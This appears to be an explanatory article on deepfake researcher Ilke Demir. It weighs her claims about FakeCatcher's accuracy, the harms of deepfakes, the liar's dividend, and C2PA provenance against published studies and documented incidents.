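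The closest substitute for an independent test comes from Harraq and Aldwairi, who trained colour-based detectors on one collection, Celeb-DF++, and tested them on real videos from another, FaceForensics++. The detectors classified more than 99% of these real videos as fake, but only between 1% and 18% of real YouTube videos gathered in the same way as the training set. They had largely learned to recognise where a video came from. CLIP, a general image-recognition system, had a similar problem, so it isn't specific to pulse signals.

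FakeCatcher's published results don't rule out something similar. It scored 83.10% on FaceForensics++ after training on Celeb-DF, and 80.60% after training on the online collection. FaceForensics++ has four fakes for every real video, so if the test kept that ratio, calling everything fake would have scored 80%. Ciftci and colleagues did not report how many real videos were classified as real in these tests, which would settle the question.

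Other kinds of detector have also performed poorly on material from outside the laboratory. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, collected 173 political videos that had circulated on social media, most of them fake and most low-resolution. The best of the 15 academic and government detectors they tried had an AUROC of 73.67% on the videos. Three commercial tools labelled 77.27%, 75.14% and 44.51% of the videos correctly, all less accurate than labelling every video fake would have been. Lin and colleagues noted that several companies advertised accuracy above 98% or 99%, while four of the commercial tools in their study, which also covered images, scored below 65%. FakeCatcher was not among these tools, but the results are reason to treat Intel's 96% figure with the same caution.

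Newer generators have made detection harder. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) describes a review of 16,038 AI-generated crisis videos, 633 of which fooled all five people who judged them. Detectors did little better than chance at separating those 633 from matching real footage. One of them, BusterX++, correctly identified 94.9% of the real videos but only 3.9% of the fakes. FakeCatcher tends to make the opposite mistake, labeling real videos as fake, and it could not judge many crisis videos because it needs a visible face.

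## The dangers Demir described and the remedies Demir proposed

When Morhardt asked Demir on Intel's podcast what worried her most about deepfakes, Demir gave the example of one in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. It appeared in March 2022, about three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Demir was thinking mainly of the people watching. Someone at a safe distance might suspect a fake, but people in a war are desperate for news and not inclined to look for flaws in it. Burcu Bulgurcu, a professor interviewed for Toronto Metropolitan University's *Designing safeguards against deepfake deception in the digital age* (2026), similarly says that our automatic responses make us easier to deceive. Demir also blamed the platform, which she did not name, for waiting until users reported the video. She wanted platforms to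 run a detector on every upload and show viewers the result, for example that the system is 80% confident the video is fake.

Demir did not mention that hackers had placed the video on the website of a Ukrainian television channel. A check by social networks could therefore have slowed its spread but not stopped its release. Demir also left out that Meta, which owns Facebook, said its own staff had found and removed the video. Many Ukrainians were more prepared to doubt it than Demir suggested. Their government had warned them two weeks earlier to expect a fake surrender video, and Zelenskyy denied this one within hours.

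On Pondering AI, Demir objected to vague labels such as "unlikely" and preferred a confidence score such as 90%, which she said reflects the model's accuracy on a documented dataset. But viewers will probably take the score as the chance that the video they are watching is fake. That chance can be much lower on a site where most uploads are real.

Nevala pointed out that OpenAI's detector for AI-written text had caught only 26% of it in a difficult test and had wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A student accused of cheating might not know how to dispute a number like that. Demir agreed that the public needed more education and said her team was running user studies on how people understand these results.

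### The harms Demir named

The dangers Demir listed for Morhardt included political misinformation, forgery, fake court evidence and sexual content. She also mentioned a chief executive who lost millions to a cloned voice, though she may have been combining two cases. In 2019, a cloned voice deceived the head of a British energy company, but the loss was about €220,000. In 2020, thieves stole $35 million, but they deceived a branch manager, not a chief executive. Losses on this scale have happened since, as in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues.

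Sexual content is far more common. Demir told TechChannel that it made up more than 96% of deepfakes, citing a 2019 report that was evidently Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes*. In her lecture abstract *Embattling for a Deep Fake Dystopia*, she wrote that one bot had produced fake nudes of more than 680,000 women. Sometimes nobody intends the harm. Demir described a user of the portrait app Lensa who had uploaded no nude photos but got nude pictures back. She explained that a generator tends to produce more nudes of a group if its training data contains many of them.

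Demir hoped that widespread detection would drive the apps that make sexual deepfakes into the "deep dark web". But detection is a poor remedy for this harm. Labeling the Zelenskyy video fake would have corrected the lie that made it dangerous, but a label does much less for a woman whose classmates already know that the sexual image of her they are sharing is fake.

### The erosion of trust

Demir's larger fear was that trust would erode as such cases piled up. People would share deepfakes with friends and family without realising it, and trust each other less when they found out. Once they knew that any video could be fake, they would hesitate to believe real ones too. Someone caught in a genuine, shameful video could then call it a deepfake, Demir told Guarino, and "they can get away with it". Eventually, a person telling the truth on camera could no longer expect to be believed.

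Demir called this the "social erosion of trust" and said the idea had come up at a workshop at the University of California, Los Angeles, mostly among the social scientists. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already described one part of it, the benefit to liars, in *Deep Fakes* (2019). They called this benefit the "liar's dividend" and argued that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes.

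People have tried to exploit the liar's dividend. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, and the judge rejected the argument. The tactic is older than deepfake technology. Sam Gregory of WITNESS says in Carnegie Council's *Prepararse, no entrar en pánico* that by 2018, journalists and human rights defenders were already used to having their stories dismissed as fake.

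Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether the tactic works in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as false. These denials won back support when the report was written but mostly failed when it was on video. They did not reduce general trust in the media.

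This supports only part of Demir's account. Falsely calling something a fake can help the person who does it, but it worked least well against video, the medium she worried about most, and it did not lead to general distrust. The result for video may not last, though. Siwei Lyu, who researches deepfakes, wrote in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025) that their quality had improved during 2025 far more than many experts expected. Claiming that a real video is a deepfake is more believable when everyone has seen a convincing deepfake. A cybersecurity expert quoted in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* made much the same prediction as Demir, that people who can't tell what is legitimate "question everything", but this was the expert's impression rather than a measured result.

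### Advice that could make things worse

Morhardt asked what to tell her children about internet videos. Demir replied, "Don't believe everything you see digitally," and said she hoped there would be online tools for checking suspicious videos.

Warning people about deepfakes may encourage the general disbelief that Demir feared. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested such warnings in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). People who had read about deepfakes were no better at spotting manipulated videos, but they were more likely to think the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones.

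The trouble with a general warning may be that it gives people a reason to doubt everything but no way to decide what to doubt. The Ukrainian government's warning was more useful because it described a particular fake to expect.

Demir gave better advice in the later interview *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?*, when Duncan asked why deepfakes should concern people. Demir suggested that viewers first consider whether the person would really say such a thing and look into the background, then try a few detectors and weigh the results with their own judgement. Researching a claim can confirm a real video as well as expose a fake. The detectors are the weaker part of this advice, since the commercial tools that Lin and colleagues tested did poorly on political videos.

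Looking harder at the picture is unlikely to help viewers spot a deepfake much. Demir told Guarino that viewers could once spot mismatched edges or odd symmetry, but that the fakes had become too good for this. Speakers at a technology show described by IEEE (2026) concluded that credibility now depends on the source's reputation, not the content.

### Why detection was only the short-term answer

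Demir was already calling detection an "intermediate solution" in the conversation with Dhillon that Xyonix transcribed, because generators might improve enough to defeat it. For the long term, she put her hopes in provenance, a record of where a piece of media came from and what has happened to it since. She told Morhardt that the record should state who made the media, how and why, and whether the people in it consented. It should also list later edits, who made them, and whether they had permission.

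The best time to start the record is when someone takes the picture. A camera could mark every photograph, but Demir thought getting all the world's manufacturers to agree might take too long. A generator could build the information into whatever it produces. Editing software could also add a signature, but a record that starts there will cover only the editing, not the original creation.

Demir said it is "too late" by the time someone watches the video. If its history wasn't recorded, nobody can reconstruct it, so only detection is left. Software may still be able to identify which generator made a fake. Demir and Ciftci built a program for this, and Intel reports that it identified the source in 93.39% of cases. But a classifier like this can only choose among the generators in its training data, and even a correct answer doesn't show who used the generator or why.

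Morhardt asked whether this would require a central authority to verify videos. Demir wanted the information to be part of the media itself, like a watermark, rather than relying on "someone to stamp it". A decoder could then read the information whenever someone opened or downloaded the file, and would report that the video was not authentic if the expected key was missing.

That would avoid having an official approve each video, but people would still have to trust whoever decides which keys are genuine and whoever supplies the decoder. A missing key would also be weak evidence that a video is fake until nearly all real media had one. Until then, a decoder that rejected media without a key would also reject old home movies and footage from phones that don't add one.

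### C2PA in practice

Demir's main hope for provenance was C2PA, an industry group that publishes an open technical standard for recording it. C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, but in the transcripts of both Intel's podcast and Pondering AI, the name begins "Coalition for Content Protection". The mistake matters a little because the standard lets people check content's history but doesn't protect it from copying or alteration. Intel listed the members at the time as Adobe, Arm, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic.

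Under the C2PA standard, a camera or program attaches a record to the file and signs it cryptographically. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the content, so if someone changes the picture without signing a new record, the fingerprint no longer matches. The file can contain the record, as Demir wanted. But the software that checks the record also consults a list of approved certificate issuers, so C2PA still relies on the sort of outside authority she hoped to avoid.

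Adoption of the standard has gone further than Demir's doubts about camera makers would suggest. Leica, Sony and Nikon have released cameras that support it. OpenAI has attached records to Sora videos since the generator's public launch in December 2024. In 2025, Google's Pixel 10 phones began attaching them to every photo taken with their standard camera app.

In September 2025, Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found that the Z6III camera could be made to sign a picture it had not taken. A valid signature is therefore only as reliable as the device that adds it. Demir had raised a similar concern on Pondering AI, where she said a camera's watermark must be one that a generator can't copy.

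Provenance records also fail to inform viewers when platforms remove or hide them. In October, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its provenance record intact to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would see it.

Intel acknowledged early on that not all media would be certified and that other checks would still be necessary. Detection may therefore be needed beyond the short term, because people who want to deceive others have good reason to use tools that add no certification record, or to remove the record afterwards.

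Dhillon raised a different objection. He could see why provenance would appeal to "rational, geeky people", but wondered whether those who stormed the Capitol would accept it or work it into a new conspiracy theory. Demir agreed that trust was eroding and turned to legislation, which she hoped might at least slow the spread of fakes. She didn't really answer his objection, because a record showing that a video came from a particular news agency can't make anyone trust the agency.

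### Deepfakes made with permission

Provenance also mattered to Demir because she didn't want to eliminate deepfakes. Her colleagues at Intel Studios had made one during the pandemic. They were filming a series for augmented reality, which places 3D images in the viewer's surroundings, and had captured the host in 3D for the first two episodes. When he couldn't travel for the third, he filmed himself at home reading the script. The team then transferred his expressions and gestures from the video to the earlier 3D capture.

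Demir's favourite example was a documentary about persecuted LGBTQ people, evidently *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020). The filmmakers gave their subjects other faces, which hid their identities but let the audience see their emotions. Demir thought that therapy patients could use the same technique to stay anonymous while letting the therapist see their expressions.

A perfect detector would label all of these videos fake. It couldn't show that the host agreed to his deepfake or that the documentary's subjects needed theirs for safety. A provenance record could include that information, which is a stronger argument for provenance than the likelihood that detectors will fall behind.

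Consent doesn't settle every case, however. Demir also praised the Dalí Museum in Florida for its deepfake of Salvador Dalí, who died in 1989 and could not have agreed to it. She said such videos can make people "say things that maybe they did not before", which is close to her definition of a harmful deepfake. Visitors to the museum presumably know they are watching a deepfake, which suggests that honesty towards the audience matters as well as consent from the person shown.

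Demir and her colleagues also used deepfakes to protect privacy. Their system My Face My Choice alters shared photos by giving invented faces to people who don't want to be recognised. The new face is as different from the real one as possible but keeps the expression. Demir told Nevala that it defeated seven face recognition programs 65% of the time on average. Nevala observed that this still left many people recognisable. Demir replied that if enough invented faces circulated, the programs would have to search through so many more candidates that their accuracy would keep falling. That effect depends on very wide use, and she told Guarino that no platform had adopted the system yet.

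### "We're not doomed"

Demir's later podcasts gave more attention to tools people can use before anything goes wrong. Duncan still introduced Demir as an Intel scientist in an undated episode, which is probably from 2024 or later because Demir said FakeCatcher was first published more than five years earlier. Demir had apparently left Intel by spring 2025, since Pastor and Demir spoke of the job in the past tense in *Dr. Ilke Demir, Ph.D*, which Audible dates to 2 April.

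The tool Demir described to Duncan in most detail was My Art My Choice, which is meant to stop image generators from imitating an artist's work. It makes small changes to a picture before the artist puts it online. To a person, the protected copy should look much like the original, but a generator that tries to imitate it produces noisy images that don't resemble the artist's style.

This kind of protection may not last. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024), Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr tested three similar tools and got around all of them with simple methods, such as enlarging the image with ordinary software. They did not test My Art My Choice. Artists also can't use My Art My Choice to protect copies already online, or strengthen the protection against newer methods once someone has downloaded a protected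 picture.

UnHacked, a podcast for business owners, covered financial scams and damage to a company's reputation in its episode with Demir. The podcast recommended My Art My Choice and C2PA in the episode description, and its hosts summed up her message as "we're not doomed". C2PA could help a business prove that its official videos are genuine, but it wouldn't stop a caller from impersonating the boss with a cloned voice. An employee who gets such a call would be safer hanging up and calling the boss back on a known number.

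Demir was also hopeful about detection, telling Duncan that the blood-flow signal "hasn't been faked yet" and giving a new reason to expect this to continue. She said generators learn from the flattering, filtered pictures that people post of themselves, so they get better at making faces beautiful but not at copying the imperfections of real ones. That may be true of faces generated from scratch, but it doesn't apply to the face swaps in the Berlin study, which retained a pulse from real footage.

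When Duncan asked what kept her awake at night, Demir said "uninformed people in power", not AI. She worried that leaders who saw only AI's dangers would cut funding for responsible research, and that others would use AI carelessly. Her example was police who rely on face recognition without having a person check the match.

Demir now runs Cauth AI and has turned to fake satellite images, which can't be detected through blood flow or gaze. In a keynote talk listed by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, she warns that anyone with a consumer graphics card can now make convincing ones, and that they are already spreading misinformation in wars. She recommends using detection together with provenance records and watermarks, and no longer presents detection as a stopgap until provenance is ready.
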